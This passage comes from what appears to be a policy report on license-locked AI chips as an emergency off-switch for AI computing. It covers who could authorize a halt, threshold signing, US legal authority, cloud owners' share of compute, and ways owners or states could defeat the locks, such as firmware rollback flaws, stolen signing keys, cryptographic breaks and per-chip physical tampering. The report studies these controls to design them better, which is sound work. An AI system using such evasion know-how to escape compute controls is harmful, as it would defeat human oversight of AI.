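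The Act also would not create an organization able to respond within hours. The Congressional Budget Office expects the March 2026 version to require the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at BIS, the export-control agency, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. That may be enough staff to run an export rule, but probably not to run the round-the-clock signing service that short chip licenses would need.

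The Act's limited coverage is a larger problem. Under the June amendment, the Secretary would have no duty to apply the rules to chips "in the United States", and the main requirement would begin only when a chip goes abroad or changes hands there. An American laboratory could therefore train and run its most advanced models at home without any of its chips falling under the Act. The main requirement also would not apply to chips already abroad until someone moved them to another country or transferred them to a new user.

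## Who could give the order, and who could misuse it

An authorizer that can withhold chip licenses in an emergency can also withhold them to punish a critic or help a favored company. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* leaves the choice of authorizer open and suggests either a domestic regulator or a group of countries under a treaty.

### The possible authorizers

The chipmaker would be the simplest choice to give the order. It already signs the chips' firmware and knows their ID numbers, and its staff could probably turn off a license server within an hour. But it would be cutting off its own customers, so its lawyers might insist on a government order first. In ordinary times, it could use licenses to pressure customers, such as one that was also buying from a rival. Google and Amazon both design AI chips that they run in their own data centers, so they would be licensing themselves.

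A national regulator has no commercial interest in chip sales. It could act within hours if the law let an official on duty decide alone, but a hearing or a court order could take days or weeks. Aarne and Petrie warn that licenses for individual devices would give a government substantially more power over the people who use those devices.

A dispute in February 2026 suggests how a government might use that power. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms within days. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. If the Pentagon had controlled chip licenses, it could have threatened not to renew them for the computers Anthropic used.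 If it had carried out that threat, the chips would have stopped within days, even if a court later found the refusal to renew unlawful.

Under a treaty, a group of states would authorize the order. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme for flexHEGs, a few major states or blocs must all sign any change to the chips' rules, so a stricter rule can't take effect until the state least worried about the danger agrees. Letting the current rules expire can be much quicker, because one state can block a new version by refusing to sign it, though a majority could extend the old one.

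If the treaty allowed no such extension, a state that had secretly learned to break the lock on its own chips could refuse to sign for other states' chips and become the only state still computing at full scale.

The table's estimates of how long each authorizer would take to decide are rough, because none of the authorizers exists yet. After a decision to disable the chips, they would keep running until their licenses expired.

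| Authorizer | Time to decide on a halt | How it could abuse the power |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Hours if willing, longer if it wants a government order | Favoring some customers, or exempting its own chips |
| National regulator | Hours if one official can decide, days or weeks with a hearing | Putting pressure on companies, critics or foreign buyers |
| Several organizations that sign together | Hours if enough of them are on call | A few could stop everyone's chips |
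| States under a treaty | Hours if one state's refusal is enough, weeks if all must agree | Demanding concessions in return for a signature |

Agreeing on a trigger in advance would shorten the debate. Al Ramiah and colleagues favor a limit on the computation used in training, because officials can measure it, whereas tests of a model's abilities may miss unforeseen dangers. They also want regulators to be able to change the limit quickly. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission update the Act's computing thresholds without full approval from Parliament. But officials could not use a limit on training to decide when to halt a finished model that had begun to cause harm.

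### Why three refusals can outvote three approvals

Organizations can share the power to sign licenses through threshold signing. For example, six organizations could each hold part of a key, and any four together could issue a license.

One way to divide the private key is to give each organization a different point on a secret cubic curve. The designers choose the curve and use the height at which it crosses the vertical axis as the key. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and four determine a cubic curve, so any four of the organizations' points are enough to work out the key, but three are consistent with every possible key.

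Each organization uses its own point to compute part of a signature, without having to reveal the point to the others. Four parts combine into a complete signature, and the chip needs only one public key to check that signature.

A thief would have to steal four of the six parts to issue licenses. But just three organizations can stop all the chips by refusing to sign, because the other three cannot produce a license without a fourth. In general, if a license needs k of n signers, a halt takes n − k + 1 refusals. If the chips instead relied on a shutdown command with the same four-of-six rule, four organizations would have to agree to the halt, and any three could prevent it.

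The number of signatures also affects how often chips might stop by accident. The last column of the table assumes that each signer is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed for a license | Refusals that cause a halt | Key parts a thief needs | Chance that a renewal fails by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 in a trillion |
| 4 of 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 in 51,000 |
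| 6 of 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 in 17 |

With two renewals a day, a system that needed all six signatures would miss about 43 renewals a year, while one that needed any four would miss about one every 70 years. A short failure would not stop chips that still had permission in reserve. Real failures are less independent than these figures assume. If all six organizations used the same signing software, one bug could disable them together.

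Since licenses would be needed day and night, each organization would probably run a server that signed them automatically. To order a halt, three of the six organizations would switch off their servers. They would not need to persuade the other three, which could save hours in an emergency. But three organizations could also stop the chips for selfish reasons, or refuse licenses only to one country or company.

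Aarne and Petrie consider a system in which states have different numbers of votes and smaller states might act as a bloc. They expect major states to demand enough votes to block new rules, because other states could otherwise throttle a type of chip used mainly in one country or force a leading country to share its technology. In a system that requires four of six votes, three votes are enough to block a rule. If the same votes controlled licenses, a single state with three votes could also stop every chip.

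Aarne and Petrie suggest making abuse harder by having chips accept a license signed by any one of several major states. Nobody could then disable a chip unless all those states refused to license it. In an emergency, though, a single state that doubted the danger, or hoped to profit from continuing, could keep the chips running. A thief with one state's key could do the same.

A baseline ruleset would limit the harm by letting small clusters run regardless of what the authorizer decided. A serious drawback, Petrie and Aarne point out, is that the authorities could not repair a security flaw found in that fallback software without the owners' cooperation.

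### What US law allows now

No US statute clearly authorizes an official to order a company to stop its AI chips. The closest existing powers come from laws written for other purposes. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) ranks these powers by how useful they might be for AI oversight in general. The most promising include the Defense Production Act, the export regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). But the Institute for Law & AI, which published the memo, concludes that a robust oversight system would almost certainly need new legislation.

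The Defense Production Act lets the president put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders and direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. A study from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, argues that President Biden lacked authority under the Act for parts of an executive order on AI, and emphasizes that the Act is meant to make critical technology available when defense requires it. An order to shut chips down seems even further from that purpose.

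A president might try an indirect route, such as claiming a cloud company's entire capacity for defense work and then leaving it idle. This use of the Act is untested, and the company could argue that the defense work was a pretext. The Volokh Conspiracy's analysis of the Anthropic dispute finds that the Act's reach depends entirely on what the government demands.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) requires a declared national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. It mainly covers dealings in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The president might use it to stop a foreign company from renting American chips, but it is poorly suited to stopping an American laboratory from training a model in the United States. Export regulations have a similar weakness because they mainly cover goods, software and technology that go to foreign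 countries or people.

Bullock et al. rank section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 among the less promising options. It gives the president emergency powers over radio stations and some devices that emit radio waves, so it would be hard to apply to a data center. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considered whether the president could make developers submit models for vetting. It shortlisted the Defense Production Act, IEEPA and the Communications Act, but quickly dismissed the last two. A compulsory shutdown would be more drastic than vetting, and probably harder to justify under the same laws.

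Declaring a national emergency gives the president access to emergency powers in other statutes, each with its own limits, according to *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program. A declaration alone would therefore not settle whether the president could order AI chips disabled. An article from Columbia Law School cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Biden v. Nebraska* for the principle that an emergency does not free the president from the limits in those statutes.

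Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that an agency would need authority from Congress and the ability to move fast. The Constitution may also restrict a new law. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers the algorithms behind AI models but not the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They consider government classification of AI research a clear case of prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens. Stopping a chip does not directly forbid anyone to publish, so it may be easier to defend. A developer could still argue that the order prevented it from producing protected speech, and it is unclear how a court would rule.

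The July 2026 proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order the largest models to be shut down would give officials clearer authority if it became law. For now, officials who wanted a halt within hours would have to rely on a disputed reading of an older statute or on voluntary cooperation.

### Calling the cloud companies

Cooperation from a few companies could cover a lot of AI computing, because they own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of the hardware is also in the United States, which has received 72% of new capacity since 2022, compared with about 10% for China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

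Calling the owners would reach more chips than calling the leading AI developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers were using at the end of 2025, measured as a number of H100 chips:

- OpenAI: 1.74 million
- Google DeepMind: 1.58 million
- Anthropic: 1.19 million
- Meta's AI laboratory: 1.00 million
- SpaceXAI: 0.62 million

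These add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 16 million were operating worldwide, so the five developers were using about 38%. The individual estimates are uncertain. DeepMind, for example, could have been using anywhere from 1.0 million to 2.5 million.

A call to the owners could also stop a developer that disagreed with the halt. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's are Amazon and Google. SpaceX, for example, now also rents computing power to both Anthropic and Google. These arrangements change, so officials would need an up-to-date list of suppliers, with a contact at each who could act at night.

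Contacting companies works better than contacting only the largest sites. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that just over 60 giant data centers, some still under construction, have a combined capacity equal to about 27% of the AI computing power in use worldwide. Most of the world's chips are therefore in smaller data centers, but one company may run many of those.

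A cloud company that agreed to help could suspend accounts or cut power to servers within minutes or hours, without waiting for licenses to expire. It could also be more selective than an on-off lock, because it knows which customers are using which machines. Google and Meta also use AI chips for advertising and recommendations, and their engineers could stop a training run without interrupting those services. The same companies would also be the easiest to reach if they had locked chips, so for most of the world's AI computing, calling the company would be quicker and less disruptive than letting licenses run out.

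If the owners' shares were the same for chips in operation, shutting down the five largest owners' chips would leave the other 29% running, equivalent to about 4.6 million H100s. That is more than two and a half times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. One developer would struggle to gather all these chips for a single project because they belong to many owners, but each owner could continue its own work.

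### When a lock would add something

A lock would help most against an owner that refused to stop. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, or roughly $137 million a day. With that much money at stake, a developer or its suppliers might challenge a shutdown order in court. Without a lock, their chips could keep running unless the government obtained and enforced an order. A lock would stop the chips when their licenses expired, and the company would then need a quick ruling to restart them. A halt would be much faster, but the government would also have more power to stop a company for bad reasons.

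The authority may not know whom to call about stolen or smuggled chips. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it does not show where they are. Epoch AI's ownership estimates leave out smuggled chips and assign a significant minority of capacity to unnamed owners.

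If those chips had license locks, the authority could disable them without finding them, but it would have to know which licenses to refuse. A smuggler might keep collecting licenses through a front company that appeared to be a lawful owner.

Foreign owners of AI chips may refuse to shut them down, even if we know who they are. American companies could shut down the data centers they run abroad, but a Chinese company would have little reason to comply with a request from Washington. A hardware lock could stop that company's Nvidia chips if they had been made with one and the United States controlled the keys. The lock would have no effect on AI chips designed by Huawei, a Chinese company.

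### The kill-switch dispute of 2025

China has already objected to the possibility of American control over the chips it uses. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulators were worried about possible "tracking and positioning" features. Congress had been considering the Chip Security Act since May.

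Nvidia answered in August with a statement in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which said the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the statement's author as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official.

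The summons shows that suspicion of a hidden lock could cause trouble for an American chipmaker in a major market, but not that the H20 had one. Nvidia had a commercial reason to deny that the chip had a lock, but its technical arguments against a lock still need an answer.

#### Hackers and hostile states

Reber called kill switches "a gift to hackers" and argued that a single control point would put many systems at risk. Reber's statement lists GPUs in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers could disable chips used in health care or critical infrastructure, and that people could die if those systems had no backup.

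Both cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the access system in 1994. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

Unlike the Clipper system, which was meant to let officials read private messages, a license lock need not give the authorizer access to the owner's data. Even a forged license would let a chip run longer, not switch it off. Aarne and Petrie would put such controls only on specialized AI chips, so a GPU in a hospital scanner need not have them.

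An attacker could cause a shutdown by disabling the license service, and a hostile state would have a strong reason to try. Hospitals that rent computing power from an affected data center could lose service. Longer licenses would give the authorizer more time to restore the license service before they expired, so the risk is greatest with the short license periods that a fast halt would require.

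Reber also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. The comparison fits a shutdown command, which anyone who gained control of the system could send immediately. A license lock is more like a car that needs a new code from the dealer every week. The dealer can't stop the car mid-trip, but it won't run for long if the dealer withholds the next code.

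#### Lost and stolen keys

If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, no one could issue licenses and all the chips would eventually stop for good. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends encrypted backups in several places, with strict control over who can enter them. In a four-of-six system, an attacker would need to destroy three key parts and all their backups. Each backup makes permanent loss less likely but gives thieves another copy to steal.

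A thief with enough key parts could issue unlimited licenses and defeat the lock. The paper suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to contain the damage. If a million chips were divided into 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 50,000 of them.

The embedded design's public keys are part of the circuit, so the authorizer could not replace a lost or stolen key on chips already in use. With a firmware lock, the chipmaker could send an update containing a new public key, but an owner who had the stolen key would have no reason to install the update.

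#### Buyers who go elsewhere

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects that security mechanisms could drive foreign customers to other suppliers, including Chinese firms. China's reaction to the H20 makes this plausible. A company or government that depends on AI would be taking a risk by using chips that Washington could let expire during a trade dispute.

Shared control might reassure some buyers. If a license from any one of several governments were enough to keep chips running, the United States could not cut off a customer alone. A public design, which Petrie and colleagues want for flexHEGs, might also help. Neither measure is likely to satisfy a government that wants chips no foreign power can disable, and China can buy from Huawei instead.

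A law requiring locks on all AI chips sold in the United States would leave American buyers with fewer alternatives. Even if every buyer elsewhere chose chips without locks, locks could eventually cover about 72% of new capacity, assuming the geographical split stayed the same. But American cloud companies own much of that capacity, and a phone call to them could stop it sooner. The foreign owners least likely to comply with such a call are also the most likely to avoid chips with locks.

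## Protecting the lock against tampering

The owner of a locked chip has physical access to it and can study it for years, so somebody will probably unlock at least one chip eventually. But one working chip is of little use to a developer that needs 100,000, so Petrie gives priority to stopping attacks that an owner could repeat on thousands of chips at low cost.

| Kind of attack | What one success unlocks | Main defenses |
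|---|---|---|
| Software flaw in the lock | Every chip that will run the flawed version | Testing before release, compulsory updates |
| Stolen signing key | Every chip that trusts the key | Splitting the key, using different keys for different batches |
| Break in the cryptography | Every chip that relies on that algorithm | Several algorithms in each chip |
| Weakness planted in design or manufacture | Every chip in the production run | Public designs, dismantling a random sample of chips |
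| Reading a secret out of a chip | One chip, if no two chips share a secret | Storing no secrets, or different ones in each chip |
| Disturbing or altering the circuits | One chip at a time | Many separate checks, sealed enclosures |

### Attacks that spread to every chip

A software flaw is dangerous because an owner who finds it can exploit it across a whole data center in the time it takes to load a file. Rollback protection, which stops a chip from going back to older firmware, only partly helps. Suppose version 7 has a flaw and the chipmaker corrects it in version 8. A chip that has moved to version 8 will refuse version 7, but a chip still on version 6 will accept it because the number is higher and the signature is genuine. Petrie warns that owners of such chips could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely.

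Stolen keys can also spread easily. An attacker could steal the keys that sign licenses, or the key that the chipmaker uses to sign firmware. With the firmware key, the attacker could approve a version that has no lock. An employee of the chipmaker who already has access to that key could do the same.

Ansari thinks the more serious threat from states is a weakness planted during design, manufacturing or packaging, because every chip in the production run would have it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing images of their circuits with that design. For flexHEGs, Petrie and Aarne suggest buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and using the majority result. A single corrupt manufacturer then couldn't unlock the chip, although it might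 find a way to sabotage it.

### A secret project and a state

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. The main attacker it assumes is a secret non-governmental project with about $1 billion and a lot of hardware expertise. That budget allows $100,000 for each of 10,000 chips, several times the price of an H100. A project might pay that if it could not buy unlocked chips. With a million chips, it could spend only $1,000 on each.

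The paper's more ambitious goal is a lock that can withstand a state that has the chips and works on them openly. Such a state might have helped design or manufacture the chips, and might know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography.

The need for secrecy limits what an attacker can do. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company breaking domestic rules would trust only a few employees with the work, for fear of whistleblowers, though dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A state working in secret might use hundreds of specialists. If it openly abandoned an agreement, it could assign thousands and set up a production line for unlocking chips. The threat of being caught would no longer deter it, so only the lock's own defenses would protect the chips from tampering.

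### One check or thousands

The firmware lock relies on only a few checks. Petrie acknowledges that physical attacks could defeat it on current hardware, but thinks they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Ansari cites RAND's finding that the H100's security features, designed for cloud customers who share machines, do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack. Some attacks disturb a chip so that it makes an error during a check. Designers can make this harder by having the chip repeat important checks and compare the results.

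Defenders of a computer system usually have to protect all of it, because an attacker needs only one way in. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues that thousands of separate locks would shift the burden to the attacker, who has to defeat the locks without breaking the circuits around them.

Suppose a chip has 10,000 security blocks and an attacker has to alter half of them. If each alteration has a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip undamaged, the chance that the chip survives all 5,000 is 0.999<sup>5,000</sup>, or about 0.7%. If the attacker's success rate rises to 99.99%, the chip's chance of survival rises to 61%. But at ten minutes per block, a machine working around the clock would still need 35 days to alter one chip.

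The paper proposes placing the lock's transistors right beside the ones that do the chip's work, which would make each alteration riskier. The circuits in advanced chips are also too fine for the most common editing tools. Auditors would need to confirm that no useful route through the chip avoids the blocks.

None of this helps if the blocks share a design flaw, which is why the paper mixes several kinds in each chip.

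Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors per block is enough once designers add protection against induced errors and leaked secrets. Leaks matter less for the main type of block, which stores only a public key, but protection against induced errors would still take space. If this protection made each block five times as large, 10,000 blocks would use 2.5% of an H100's transistors instead of 0.5%. That would be a real but probably not prohibitive cost to the chipmaker.

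### Seals, sensors and inspections

A tamper-evident enclosure shows damage that an inspector can find later. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and continuous video from the monitoring of nuclear material, and note that data centers usually have cameras already. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, and a battery in case the power is cut. It erases the chip's keys or disables the chip as soon as the sensors detect a break-in.

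Petrie and colleagues would keep this self-destruct system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The system protects the lock without giving the authority another way to order a halt. It must avoid false alarms, since each one could destroy an expensive chip.

Detection times vary widely by method. Active sensors can respond in a matter of milliseconds. Another method derives a secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure, so damaging the wall destroys the key, but checking the key may take seconds. Devices could also send a regular "all OK" signal, and the authority would learn of a problem when a signal failed to arrive.

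If chips are protected only by seals, tampering goes undetected until an inspector checks them. No inspection program for locked AI chips exists yet, so the frequency of visits is still open. If inspectors came once a month and never missed a broken seal, tampering would go unnoticed for two weeks on average and a month at most. However, they could not check every chip in a large data center. If an owner had altered 1% of the chips, inspectors would have to examine about 230 at random for a 90% chance of finding at least one.

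Tamper-resistant enclosures are already used on hardware that protects cryptographic keys. As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four such devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for this hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. An AI chip is much harder to enclose because it gives off far more heat. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but find it hard to estimate the cost per device.

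Ansari argues that it is enough if defeating the lock costs companies and criminal groups more than obeying it, and if a state that defeats it leaves evidence. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating but cannot physically prevent it. That standard suits a treaty meant to last decades, but evidence found after a three-week halt has ended would come too late.

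### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already sold chips with a lock that many owners wanted to defeat. In February 2021, it released the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for video games, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency. Miners were buying up graphics cards, and Nvidia wanted more cards to reach gamers. Nvidia said the card's driver (the software that operates it), firmware and chip checked one another to prevent users from removing the limiter.

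The limiter on that card lasted less than three weeks. In March, Nvidia accidentally published a test version of the driver that left out the restriction. It withdrew the file, but people had already copied it.

Nvidia put a revised mining limiter on new cards from May 2021. By August, programmers had found ways to keep it from fully recognizing mining, and recovered about 70% of the cards' normal mining speed. In May 2022, NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, announced software that restored full speed on most of the cards. The limiter had worked fully for about three months and partly for about nine more. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, so the limiter failed about four months before it stopped being needed.

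The later failure applies only partly to chip licenses, because a license lock stops all work on the chip, so there is no permitted task for a blocked one to imitate. The March accident is more relevant, because any chipmaker could sign and release the wrong file. Owners of AI chips would also have far more at stake than miners did, and some would have help from a government.

### When AI looks for the flaws

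AI systems can now find many software flaws, which helps both attackers and defenders. A chipmaker can use them to search its firmware for flaws before release. The program that checks a license can also be small enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it follows its specification. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia appears to have done this for security software on small processors inside its GPUs. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys the use of language models to plan security tests and check chip designs before manufacture, with an open-source Nvidia accelerator as its case study. Catching flaws at that stage is especially valuable for embedded blocks, because nobody can patch them afterwards.

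But once the chips are in use, an owner who wants to escape the lock benefits from a security flaw and has no reason to install the repair. The authorizer can refuse licenses to chips with old firmware, but that has no effect if the flaw lets them run without licenses. A flexHEG that stops unless its owner updates it every three months could leave a flaw open for that long, or indefinitely if the flaw also defeats the update rule. The chipmaker therefore has to find and repair serious flaws before a halt begins, and it would have less time to do so during a takeoff.

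### Keys and algorithms fixed in silicon

AI may also weaken the mathematics behind the lock. On December 2, 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A day later, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery but would not name the affected algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

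It is therefore unknown whether the discovery affects ECDSA, the signature algorithm in the main embedded design. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break ECDSA in any case. An attacker who could forge ECDSA signatures could write valid licenses for every chip that relied on the algorithm, without physical access to the chips.

A website can respond to such a break by installing new software, but an embedded block's signature-checking circuit and public key are permanent, so the owner would have to buy new chips. This permanence is deliberate, because if the authorizer could replace the key, an attacker might be able to as well. Ounsworth calls the general problem "Trust-Now-Forge-Later" in a 2025 discussion, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*: a device keeps accepting the signatures its maker set it to accept, even after others can forge them.

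The firmware lock has a similar weakness. An update can change its license key, but the chip checks the chipmaker's signature before accepting any update, and the first step of that check usually can't be changed either. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) describes protecting firmware as urgent because it stays in use for a long time and is hard to update. The US National Security Agency told operators of sensitive systems to identify equipment they cannot patch, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

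Switching to quantum-resistant algorithms does not guarantee security. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, points out that they are all relatively new. In the same week as the official warnings, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new US standards. The attack does not break the standards in practice, and the NSA still recommends them, but Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident in their long-term security.

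A chip designer who cannot tell which algorithm will stay secure can use several. In the embedded design, some blocks would require an ECDSA license, others a quantum-resistant one, and others a license made with a secret key shared with the authorizer. Since the chip needs all of these blocks, an attacker would have to break every algorithm. If the chip instead accepted any one kind of license, each added algorithm would give the attacker another way to unlock it.

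If each of three algorithms has a 10% chance of failing during a chip's life, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. The failures are probably not independent, because an AI system that can break one algorithm may be good at breaking others. Choosing algorithms based on different mathematics helps reduce this risk.

One of the paper's block designs uses no cryptography and relies instead on a long list of shared secret bits. By the paper's estimate, an attacker who had seen five years of its licenses would still need about 2<sup>25</sup> guesses to forge one. At the block's limit of one guess a second, that would take roughly a year.

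Each kind of block has drawbacks. If a block relies on a shared secret, an attacker could steal that secret from the chip or the authorizer. Extra checks also take time. In *Q Safe Secure Boot*, a presentation from a company that sells quantum-resistant products, Poschmann estimates that combining old and new signatures would double startup time for two of the new algorithms. A chip that rarely starts up could tolerate that delay more easily than one that renews its licenses every hour.

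### Months to break, weeks to hold

A lock that fails after six months of attack could still enforce a three-week halt, but only if the attacker starts work when the halt begins. A determined state would probably start when it bought its first locked chip. It could find a way to break the lock years before a halt and keep it secret until then.

How much that preparation helps depends on the kind of attack. Once an owner has an exploitable software flaw or a forged signature, unlocking 100,000 chips might take hours. A physical attack still requires work on each chip. If a state had 100 workstations that could each unlock one chip a day, it could unlock 2,100 chips in three weeks, or about 2% of a 100,000-chip data center. That would be too few to resume the largest training runs but plenty to run existing models. AI could shorten the search for a physical method much more than it could shorten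 the work on each chip.

The state could also unlock chips before the halt, while their licenses were still valid and nothing looked unusual. At 100 a day, it would have 36,500 unlocked chips after a year. Seals and monthly inspections are most useful here because they could expose slow physical tampering long before an emergency, though they are too slow to stop tampering during one.

Once a takeoff has begun, it is too late to add stronger physical protection to the chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers protection against nation states, requires buyers to agree on tamper protection with chip suppliers before the design goes to the factory. An authority could still send guards and inspectors to the largest data centers within days, if the country that controlled those sites allowed it. People watching the machines could discover physical tampering within hours, when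 it might otherwise have gone unnoticed for a month.

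## Chips that have no lock

Every AI chip now in use is a legacy chip, meaning that its maker sold it without a lock. If chipmakers began adding locks tomorrow, an authority could withhold every chip license and almost all of the world's AI computing would keep running. That share would fall as locked chips came to outnumber legacy chips.

### How fast the unlocked share would fall

Suppose that from a certain date every new chip has a lock, that nobody retires an old chip, and that the world's total AI computing power doubles every D months. After t months, the total is 2<sup>t/D</sup> times what it was at the start. The unlocked part has not changed, so:

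unlocked share = 2<sup>−t/D</sup>

If D is 10, half of all computing power is unlocked after 10 months, a quarter after 20 and a tenth after 33.

The latest estimate of D is slightly shorter. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which is somewhat faster. The table shows how much the result depends on D.

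| Doubling time | Where the estimate comes from | Half unlocked after | A tenth unlocked after | A hundredth unlocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Epoch AI, sales by all major makers since 2022 | 7 months | 23 months | 47 months |
| 9 months | Epoch AI, sales by all major makers since 2024 | 9 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 10 months | Epoch AI, Nvidia's total since 2019 | 10 months | 33 months | 66 months |

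Retiring old chips would make the unlocked share fall a little faster. The effect is small because chips from the last two years make up most of the stock, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. A slowdown in sales would have a larger effect, making the share fall more slowly. Petrie and Aarne doubt that growth can continue at this rate past 2030, when AI would start to need a significant fraction of all electricity.

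These periods begin only when locked chips go on sale, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would be one to four years after work begins. If work began in January 2027 and took one year, half of all computing power would still be unlocked in October 2028 and a tenth in July 2030. If it took four years, those dates would be October 2031 and July 2033.

The formula also assumes that every chipmaker takes part. If only a fraction c of new computing power has a lock, the unlocked share can never fall below 1 − c:

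unlocked share = (1 − c) + c × 2<sup>−t/D</sup>

Nvidia's chips account for a little over 60% of the total. If Nvidia alone added locks and kept that share of sales, about 46% of the world's AI computing would still run on chips without locks after 30 months, instead of 10%, and the figure would never drop below 40%.

### A small share of a very large total

Although the unlocked share falls, the amount of unlocked computing stays the same until the old chips wear out. Epoch AI measures that amount in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's rated speed with an H100's. One Google TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

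Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, implying a total of about 20 million. (Only about 16 million were running then, because new chips can take months to install.) Growth of 2.5 times a year would bring the total to 50 million at the end of 2026. That may be too low, because the data center figures Liang reports imply about 44 million already in July.

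By January 2028, the earliest date in the example above, the total would be about 125 million H100-equivalents, none of them locked. Five years of locked sales would then reduce the unlocked share to 1%, but the unlocked chips would still exist, except for those that had failed.

A training run gives a sense of how much that is. Epoch AI has listed Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Suppose that an H100 manages 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, about 40% of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That is 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day, so:

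500,000 H100s × 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations × 29 days ≈ 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

One percent of the computing power in use today could repeat Grok 4's training in about a month. The newest models have probably taken more computation to train. Training computation for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a leading model from late 2026 would take about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which would require a tenth of the computing power in use today for a month.

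Owners would struggle to combine chips from hundreds of buildings into one training run, but a single large site might be enough. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and could complete the computing used to train Grok 4 in ten days. A halt that missed only that site would stop about 97% of the world's AI computing but leave enough for a very large training run.

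Whether the share or the amount matters more depends on the danger. The share matters more if the worry is about whoever has the most advanced AI, because leading models need more computing every year and old chips fall behind. The amount matters more if any model above a certain level of ability is dangerous, and a fixed amount of computing becomes more useful over time. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Owners of old chips benefit from the part of that fall that comes from better software, but not from the part that comes from better chips.

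### Updating chips already in use

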